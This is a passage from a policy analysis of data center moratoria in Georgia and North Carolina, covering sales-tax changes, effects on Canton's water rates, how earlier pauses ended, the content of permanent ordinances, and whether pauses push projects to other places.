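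The department also estimated how much tax companies would save if they built all 6,300 MW of the data centers then planned or under construction in the state. They would save $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion on their first equipment, then $365 million to $468 million a year on electricity and replacement equipment. Companies will probably cancel many of those projects, so these estimates are closer to a maximum than a forecast.

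On July 7, 2026, Governor Josh Stein signed a budget that repealed the electricity exemption, EY (2026) reported. Data centers began paying the tax for billing periods starting on or after August 6 and must now report the amount every quarter, according to the North Carolina Department of Revenue's *Important Notice* (2026). The equipment exemption remains.

The Department of Commerce calculated that a 50 MW data center would owe about $1.4 million a year in sales tax on electricity. At that rate, a 100 MW data center at the Canton mill would owe about $2.8 million a year. It would not have owed this tax in February, when the town adopted its moratorium.

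### Could a data center hold down Canton's water rates?

Robin Black, the Canton accountant, hoped that a huge new water customer would hold down her rates. Her possible savings would be large if the data center used evaporative cooling and small if it used closed-loop cooling.

Suppose a town has $3.65 million a year in fixed water costs and sells a million gallons a day. It has to charge $10 per thousand gallons to cover those costs. If a data center with evaporative cooling buys another 500,000 gallons a day and the town needs no new equipment, the charge can fall to $6.67. If a data center with closed-loop cooling buys 50,000 gallons a day, the charge falls only to $9.52.

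Forest City's data center uses evaporative cooling, according to Building Design + Construction's *Facebook's data center complex has become economic engine*. A similar data center could lower Canton's water rates noticeably, but it would lower sewer rates less, because evaporated water never reaches the sewer. On a hot day, only about a fifth of the water used by a 100 MW data center would reach the sewer. Canton needs more help with sewage than with water, since it has to build a new treatment plant.

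Relying on one big customer is also risky. If Canton built extra water capacity for a data center that later closed, residents would have to pay for that capacity, and they have already seen with the mill how suddenly a large company can leave. The town could reduce this risk by requiring the data center to make a minimum payment until the town had recovered the cost. It could offer the same contract to a factory that used a lot of water and employed more people.

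### What a pause costs

The expected cost of the pauses was small in Canton and unincorporated Cobb, where no company had a formal proposal. If there was a one-in-ten chance that Cobb's pause delayed a complex like the typical Atlanta one by a year, local governments would lose an average of about $2.8 million, a tenth of one year's tax. Canton would lose less if it gave tax breaks like Rutherford's.

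Nobody had filed plans in Lowndes, so the 60-day moratorium probably cost the county little or nothing. If DC BLOX had been ready to start building, a 60-day delay would have cost the county about $740,000, based on the estimate of $4.5 million a year, and a six-month delay about $2.2 million. The schools would have lost more than twice as much.

The serious risk is that the company builds elsewhere and the county permanently loses the revenue. Justice and Shepherd's 70 percent estimate covers the whole state, so it does not show that this is unlikely. A developer that would stay in Georgia without a tax exemption might still build in a neighboring county to avoid a moratorium. Residents could commute to the jobs there, but the neighboring county would collect the property tax.

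A delay can also pay for itself if officials use it to negotiate better terms. If Rutherford had lost a full year of Facebook's revenue to negotiate metro Atlanta's average discount, it would have given up about $553,000 and then gained almost $6 million every year. But a county doesn't need a moratorium to get better terms, since it can refuse a tax break at any time.

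## What has followed when such pauses ran out?

Most earlier pauses in Georgia and North Carolina with a clear outcome led to permanent rules or a ban. Local governments often took much longer than they had first announced. Meanwhile, developers kept proposing and building large data centers in both states, including in counties that had adopted pauses.

### How 15 earlier pauses ended

As of April 2026, Michael Bommarito's online inventories, *Georgia Moratoria* and *North Carolina Moratoria*, listed 24 measures in Georgia and 19 in North Carolina. He classed 15 of the 43 as past: eight as replaced, six as expired and one as rescinded.

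Some of those labels need correcting. Newton County, Georgia, had renewed its pause until October 7, 2026, not replaced it. Douglas County's pause is listed as expired, but the county has adopted data center rules that require a special use permit, according to *Notes from Chris M* (2026), which WWALS posted online. Jones County rescinded its defective zoning amendments, which are separate from its pause.

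The label "expired" is also only a guess for the pauses in LaGrange, Roswell and Troup County. Their announced end dates had passed, but Bommarito had not confirmed whether officials extended the pauses. In Buncombe County, North Carolina, planners proposed permanent rules, but it is unclear whether the commissioners adopted them.

With those corrections, the 15 cases look like this:

| What followed | Number | Places |
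|---|---|---|
| Permanent rules | 5 | Athens-Clarke, Coweta and Douglas counties and the city of Social Circle, Georgia; Henderson County, North Carolina |
| A permanent ban | 2 | Fayetteville, Georgia (data centers); McDowell County, North Carolina (cryptocurrency mines) |
| A renewed pause | 1 | Newton County, Georgia |
| No new rules | 2 | Cherokee County and probably Madison County, North Carolina |
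| A fresh start after defective rules | 1 | Jones County, Georgia |
| Unclear | 4 | LaGrange, Roswell and Troup County, Georgia; Buncombe County, North Carolina |

Ten of the cases have a reasonably clear final outcome, and seven of those led to permanent rules or a ban. That share probably overstates how often a pause produces rules, because most of the Georgia pauses began in September 2025 or later and only the quickest governments had finished by April. The five North Carolina cases are older, but they mainly concerned cryptocurrency mines.

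The inventories also omit Rockdale County, east of Atlanta, although Chauveau (2025), in *Different Perspectives in Developing Policy*, had already listed it among five metro counties with pauses. In May 2026, Rockdale extended its pause through September 8, according to On Common Ground News' *Rockdale County extends data center and battery energy storage moratorium* (2026).

The number of pauses has grown quickly since April. Thomae (2026) reported in June, in *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments*, that dozens of local governments in North Carolina had adopted one in six months. *Freeze, Study, Regulate, Repeat*, an article by the law firm Thompson Hine, names five Georgia counties missing from Bommarito's list, including Floyd and Carroll, which acted in June. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, reported that most states had at least one local pause by August.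 Many of the Georgia pauses were due to end in late 2026, so a tally in spring 2027 should be much more informative.

### Two routes to a ban

Fayetteville, a city south of Atlanta, went from a pause on new data centers to a ban within five weeks. On January 27, 2026, its planning and zoning commission rejected a data center that Crow Holdings had proposed along Highway 85. Two days later the city adopted a 90-day pause on annexations, rezonings, variances and concept plans for data centers. By March 5 it had prohibited new data centers in every zoning district. Crow Holdings had appealed the rejection to the city council but withdrew the appeal on March 18.

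A ban is quick to write because it needs no decibel limits, setbacks or cooling standards. The pause kept other developers from filing applications while the city finished the ban. It did not defeat Crow Holdings, which had already lost its first vote.

Clay County, in far western North Carolina, moved more gradually. It first paused cryptocurrency mining, then prohibited it, and on January 8, 2026 adopted a separate ban on commercial data centers. It covers facilities with a peak demand of 2 MW or more, so it should not affect ordinary companies' server rooms. The county cited its rural character, its limited infrastructure, noise, and the demand for water and power.

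Clay adopted its data center ban after North Carolina tightened its limit on downzoning in 2024, so it is a more relevant example for Canton than Waynesville's 2023 ban on mining. But Clay's ban would be a reliable example only if a court upheld it.

The list of Georgia cities that have banned or tightly restricted data centers is small but growing, according to AJC's *Data centers in Georgia*.

### Athens-Clarke County's rules

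Athens-Clarke County's combined city and county government paused new data centers on December 2, 2025. Its planning commission drafted rules, which residents and officials debated in about ten hours of meetings. In March the county commissioners extended the pause to June 5 so they could consider revisions, and they adopted the rules on April 7.

The rules allow data centers in heavy industrial zones, with closer review and closed-loop cooling. On the same night, the commissioners asked the planning commission to draft several more rules, according to Grady Newsource's *Athens Mayor, Commissioners To Decide Future Of Data Center Moratorium* (2026). These included limits on size and clustering, community benefits, a setback of at least 500 feet from any property line, and plans for energy use, water use and closing the site.

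Under the 500-foot rule, a square lot of 23 acres would have no room for a building, and a single-story building of 100,000 square feet would need about 40 acres. The rule would protect neighbors well, but it would also push developers toward large tracts, where they have more reason to build a large campus. The separate size limit would have to keep them from building one.

Athens-Clarke took a good approach for a government with little time. Its commissioners enacted basic protections first and left the harder questions for later, so a disagreement over one setback requirement could not leave the county without any rules.

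### Coweta County's rules and Project Sail

Coweta County's 180-day pause expired on November 3, 2025, and the county adopted its permanent ordinance on December 16. The six-week gap was about as long as the one in Lowndes County a year later. GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, reported that an October draft of the ordinance would have allowed data centers in industrial districts, with strict requirements on buffers, noise, traffic and utility capacity.

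On April 7, 2026, the commissioners voted three to two to rezone 829 acres for Project Sail, the 900 MW campus proposed by Atlas Development. The land had been in a rural conservation district, so the new rules did not oblige them to approve it. They attached 17 conditions to the rezoning.

Opponents then used a provision of Georgia's constitution that lets citizens put some county decisions to a vote. They needed signatures from 10 percent of registered voters, or 10,971 people. By November 20 election officials had certified 11,065, only 94 more than the minimum, with some signatures still to check. Three days later a probate judge ordered a special election for January 12, 2027, according to White-Stevens (2026), in *Will Coweta Outlaw All Data Centers?*

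Voters will decide whether to overturn the Project Sail rezoning and prohibit data centers throughout unincorporated Coweta, even on industrial land. A yes vote would undo both the project and the main result of the 2025 pause. The judge dismissed Atlas's objection because, under a 2023 Georgia Supreme Court decision, nobody has standing to object to such a petition in probate court. Atlas might still challenge the result elsewhere.

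Coweta studied the issue, wrote rules and then considered a project under them, as a pause is supposed to allow. But many residents objected to having a huge data center there at all, and better rules could not resolve that objection.

### DeKalb County's long pause

DeKalb County began with a 100-day pause in the summer of 2025 and started work on rules at about the same time. Its planning staff consulted Georgia Power, developers, the Atlanta Regional Commission and the public. The staff and the planning commission recommended approving a draft, according to DeKalb County (2026). In October 2025, one of the county's five community councils, which advise on zoning, recommended approval, while the other four wanted a delay.

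In December 2025, DeKalb County commissioners extended their pause on data centers for six months, as AJC's *DeKalb extends data center moratorium 6 months* (2025) reported. On June 9, 2026, they voted five to two to extend it again, through September 30, according to FOX 5 Atlanta.

Two weeks later they took up the latest draft, which regulated data centers by size:

- Those of 20,000 square feet or less could go on industrial land by right.
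- Those of 100,000 square feet or more would need a special land use permit.
- A campus could disturb no more than a million square feet of land, and the buffer next to homes would grow from 500 to 750 feet.

In a single day, DeKalb County commissioners voted five to two to put off a decision on draft data center regulations until August 11, then reconsidered and unanimously rejected the draft, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026).

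Rejecting it was risky. According to WABE's *DeKalb County considering regulations on data centers*, Commissioner LaDena Bolton had argued that a developer could sue and "get what they want" if the county refused all data centers without a legal basis. Her main point was sound, though she overstated the danger a little, because losing one lawsuit would not stop the county from regulating later projects. Without rules, the pause was the county's main protection on any land where a developer could claim a data center was already allowed.

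It is unclear whether that protection still exists. On November 12, 95.5 WSB named DeKalb among the counties that had "implemented their own pauses", which could describe a current pause or a past one. If the commissioners extended the pause again after September 30, DeKalb has gone more than 17 months without accepting applications. Otherwise, the county is back to the zoning code it had before the pause, after a year of work on a replacement.

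DeKalb County's planning department said in the *Data Center Text Amendment Update* that it hoped its research would serve as a foundation for future rules. The research may do so, since the commissioners could revive the draft in a few weeks if they agreed on what to change.

### Cherokee County, North Carolina, let its pause lapse

In October 2023, Cherokee County, at the western tip of North Carolina, adopted a one-year pause on high-impact facilities, including asphalt plants and cryptocurrency mines. The county already had at least three cryptocurrency mines. The pause ran out in 2024 with no new rules in place.

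In January 2026 Commissioner Ben Adams asked the board to renew the pause and add AI data centers to it. When the board did not act, Adams turned to the county's planning board, which began work on a possible ordinance. The county has no zoning, so it cannot simply confine data centers to an industrial district.

Meanwhile, a cryptocurrency mine in the community of Marble switched to AI work. A pause on new facilities might not have prevented that, but permanent rules could have addressed it. A mine's operator can change what its computers do while the fans, power lines and neighbors stay the same, which is a good reason for Canton to regulate mines and data centers together.

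Madison County, also in the North Carolina mountains, probably had a similar lapse. Its 12-month pause on data processing facilities ended in June 2024, and Bommarito found no replacement, though the county may have added new provisions to its general land use ordinance.

### Why pauses get longer

Bulloch County's commissioners could agree only on extending their pause. They adopted it in February 2026 for 90 days and extended it in May because they wanted more time for research, according to Georgia CEO's *Bulloch County Extends Data Center Moratorium as Leaders Consider Zoning Changes* (2026).

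Bulloch County's commissioners then considered a permanent data center ban. They postponed it in August and rejected it four to three on September 1, according to Direct Message News' *Bulloch County, Georgia did not reject a data center ban* (2026). On December 1, the three commissioners present, the minimum needed for a vote, unanimously extended the moratorium by another six months, according to Statesboro Herald's *Bulloch commissioners extend data center moratorium another 6 months* (2026).

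Most commissioners had refused to ban data centers, but the board was not ready to accept applications either. Commissioners can agree to wait even when they disagree about the permanent rules.

Several other places have ended up with pauses far longer than they first announced:

| Place | First announced length | Latest known end date | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulloch County, Georgia | 90 days | June 2027 | About 16 months |
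| Charlotte, North Carolina | 150 days | October 18, 2027, at the latest | About 16 months |
| Clayton County, Georgia | 120 days | December 31, 2026, at the latest | About 16 months |
| DeKalb County, Georgia | 100 days | September 30, 2026, or later | At least 15 months |
| Newton County, Georgia | 29 days | October 7, 2026 | Nearly 8 months |
| Buncombe County, North Carolina | 1 year | April 30, 2025 | 2 years |

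Cobb County and Marietta have extended their pauses too. The table leaves out places that finished on time, so it does not give an average, but it shows that a developer told to expect a 100-day pause should allow for more than a year.

Some of the delay comes from the work itself, as in Charlotte. But Athens-Clarke went from a pause to rules in about four months, and Henderson County's pause on cryptocurrency mining was only 60 days long. DeKalb had a detailed draft by the fall of 2025, and its commissioners spent most of the following year deciding whether to adopt it, so more research would probably not have helped them much.

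### What the permanent rules contain

The Energy Policy and Innovation Center at Georgia Tech has made the most systematic comparison of Georgia's rules. It reviewed the codes of about 180 cities and counties and found 19 topics that data center ordinances tend to cover, according to Georgia Tech's *EPIcenter Launches Georgia Data Center Ordinance Hub*. The topics range from where buildings can go to what happens when a data center closes. About one Georgia county in five has adopted or is writing a data center ordinance, Thompson Hine reports, citing the center.

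The rules vary widely:

| Topic | A looser approach | A stricter approach |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from neighbors | 100 feet next to homes, which is increasingly common | 500 feet from any property line, which Athens-Clarke is considering |
| Approval | By right on industrial land | A special use permit even on industrial land, as in Social Circle |
| Cooling | Closed-loop cooling or another method that saves water, as in DeKalb's rejected draft | No county water for cooling, as in Forsyth County, Georgia |
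| Noise | One ordinary decibel limit | Separate day and night limits, with a second measurement that captures low-pitched sound |
| Closure | No plan | A plan for closing the site, which Athens-Clarke is considering |

The permit rule matters most, because otherwise a company that meets the setbacks and noise limits can build without a vote. Douglas County requires a special use permit and adds standard conditions to every approval.

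Some Georgia governments don't count cooling towers and rooftop equipment toward height limits, so a building can end up taller than the limit suggests. Lowndes and Cobb both have height limits in their drafts and could avoid this by stating what counts toward the height.

Bartow County, northwest of Atlanta, limits noise to less than 65 decibels from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. and less than 55 for the rest of the day, GPB reported. Cobb's draft uses the same two limits but would not apply the lower one until 11 p.m., so families near a data center would get five fewer hours of the stricter limit than in Bartow.

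DeKalb's draft called for measuring sound on both the A-weighted and C-weighted scales, according to DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment*. The C scale registers a low hum much more fully than the usual A scale. DeKalb rejected the draft, but other counties could still copy that provision.

Strict rules can also work much like a ban. Chris Manganiello of the environmental group Chattahoochee Riverkeeper told GPB that the ordinances in Lumpkin and Forsyth counties, north of Atlanta, "may effectively eliminate" data centers and cryptocurrency mines there. Lumpkin's chairman, Chris Dockery, said data centers were a poor fit because the county has hilly land, a limited public water supply and cold-water trout streams. Lumpkin wrote its rules before any data center arrived, after a utility called about a development that would need a very large amount of electricity.

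### Do pauses stop projects or move them?

There is not enough evidence to say how often a paused project moves to another county. The clearest examples of ways around a pause involve cities, where a county's pause does not apply.

Statesboro, the seat of Bulloch County, approved a zoning change for a proposed data center site on August 18, 2026, while the county's pause was in force. Protesters had gathered outside city hall before the vote, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Southeast Georgia confronts data center wave* (2026). In Monroe County, in central Georgia, opposition to a proposed technology campus helped bring about a pause in December 2025. By April, the City of Forsyth had annexed the campus site, which put it outside the county's control. Both developers could turn to a city without leaving the county, though neither case proves that the pause caused them to do so.

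Some counties would also welcome projects that others turn away. "If you're against data centers, I can respect that, we'll take them," Bartow County's administrator, Peter Olsen, told GPB. Bartow had a data center owned by the company Switch and expected a second. Olsen put the tax revenue at $36 million. But Bartow settled its rules in January 2025, before most of Georgia's pauses began, and there is no sign that its projects came from a county that had paused.

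Developers did drop a few projects. One withdrew a proposal in Apex, North Carolina, and another dropped a request to rezone more than 600 acres in Jones County, Georgia, both after public opposition. The Apex developer withdrew before the town adopted its pause, so the pause cannot have stopped that project.

Often a pause does not apply to the project that prompted it. Thomae's report indicates that residents campaigned for a moratorium because of two planned data centers in eastern Charlotte, but that one of them, owned by American Tower Corporation, was already under construction and could continue. Rowan County, North Carolina, adopted a pause in April 2026 after concern about a site on Long Ferry Road. Its hearing notice exempted seven parcels owned by EDC Charlotte because state law did not allow the county to include them. LaGrange also excluded an existing project, on Pegasus Parkway.

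Local pauses have not shut down the data center industry in Georgia or North Carolina. In August 2026, large projects were under way or proposed in Georgia's Douglas, Coweta and DeKalb counties, all of which had adopted pauses in 2025 (Lupiani, 2026, *Georgia data center boom brings billions — and growing backlash*). Thomae counted more than 20 new projects announced in North Carolina since the start of 2025. These figures cannot show how many more projects there would have been without the pauses.

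Comparing counties that paused with counties that did not does not reliably show what a pause did, because the two groups differed beforehand. Counties often adopt a pause because developers are already interested, as Douglas did, so they may end up with more data centers than their neighbors even if the pause works. Others, such as Thomas County in southern Georgia, paused with no projects in view and may have none afterward for unrelated reasons. Route Fifty's *Data center ‘gold rush’ pits local officials’ hunt for new revenue* (2026) described how Twiggs County, in rural central Georgia, approved a huge project while DeKalb was extending its pause. The two counties have such different land and tax bases that the pause is only one of many possible explanations for any difference in what gets built.

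Displacement also complicates comparisons between counties. Suppose two neighboring counties would each get five data centers without a pause. If one adopts a pause and one project moves across the border, the first county gets four and the second gets six. Simply comparing the two counties would make it look as if the pause prevented two data centers, but the region still has ten.

Pauses also influence one another. *Coastal Georgia data center lockdown?* (Van Brimmer, 2026) reports that several governments on the Georgia coast adopted or considered restrictions after OpenAI announced its project in Effingham County. Savannah's mayor said his city would face the same pressure and had to be ready for future proposals, according to *Savannah puts data centers on ice* (Magtoto, 2026). A developer looking for a new site may therefore find that the neighboring county has just paused data centers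 too.

A better study would record each project that a pause delayed, then check whether its developer bought land, filed zoning applications or requested electricity in nearby counties over the next few years. Most of the pauses are too recent for such a study. A data center can take more than a year to build after it has land, permits and power, so a project that moved because of a pause in early 2026 might not open until 2028 or later.
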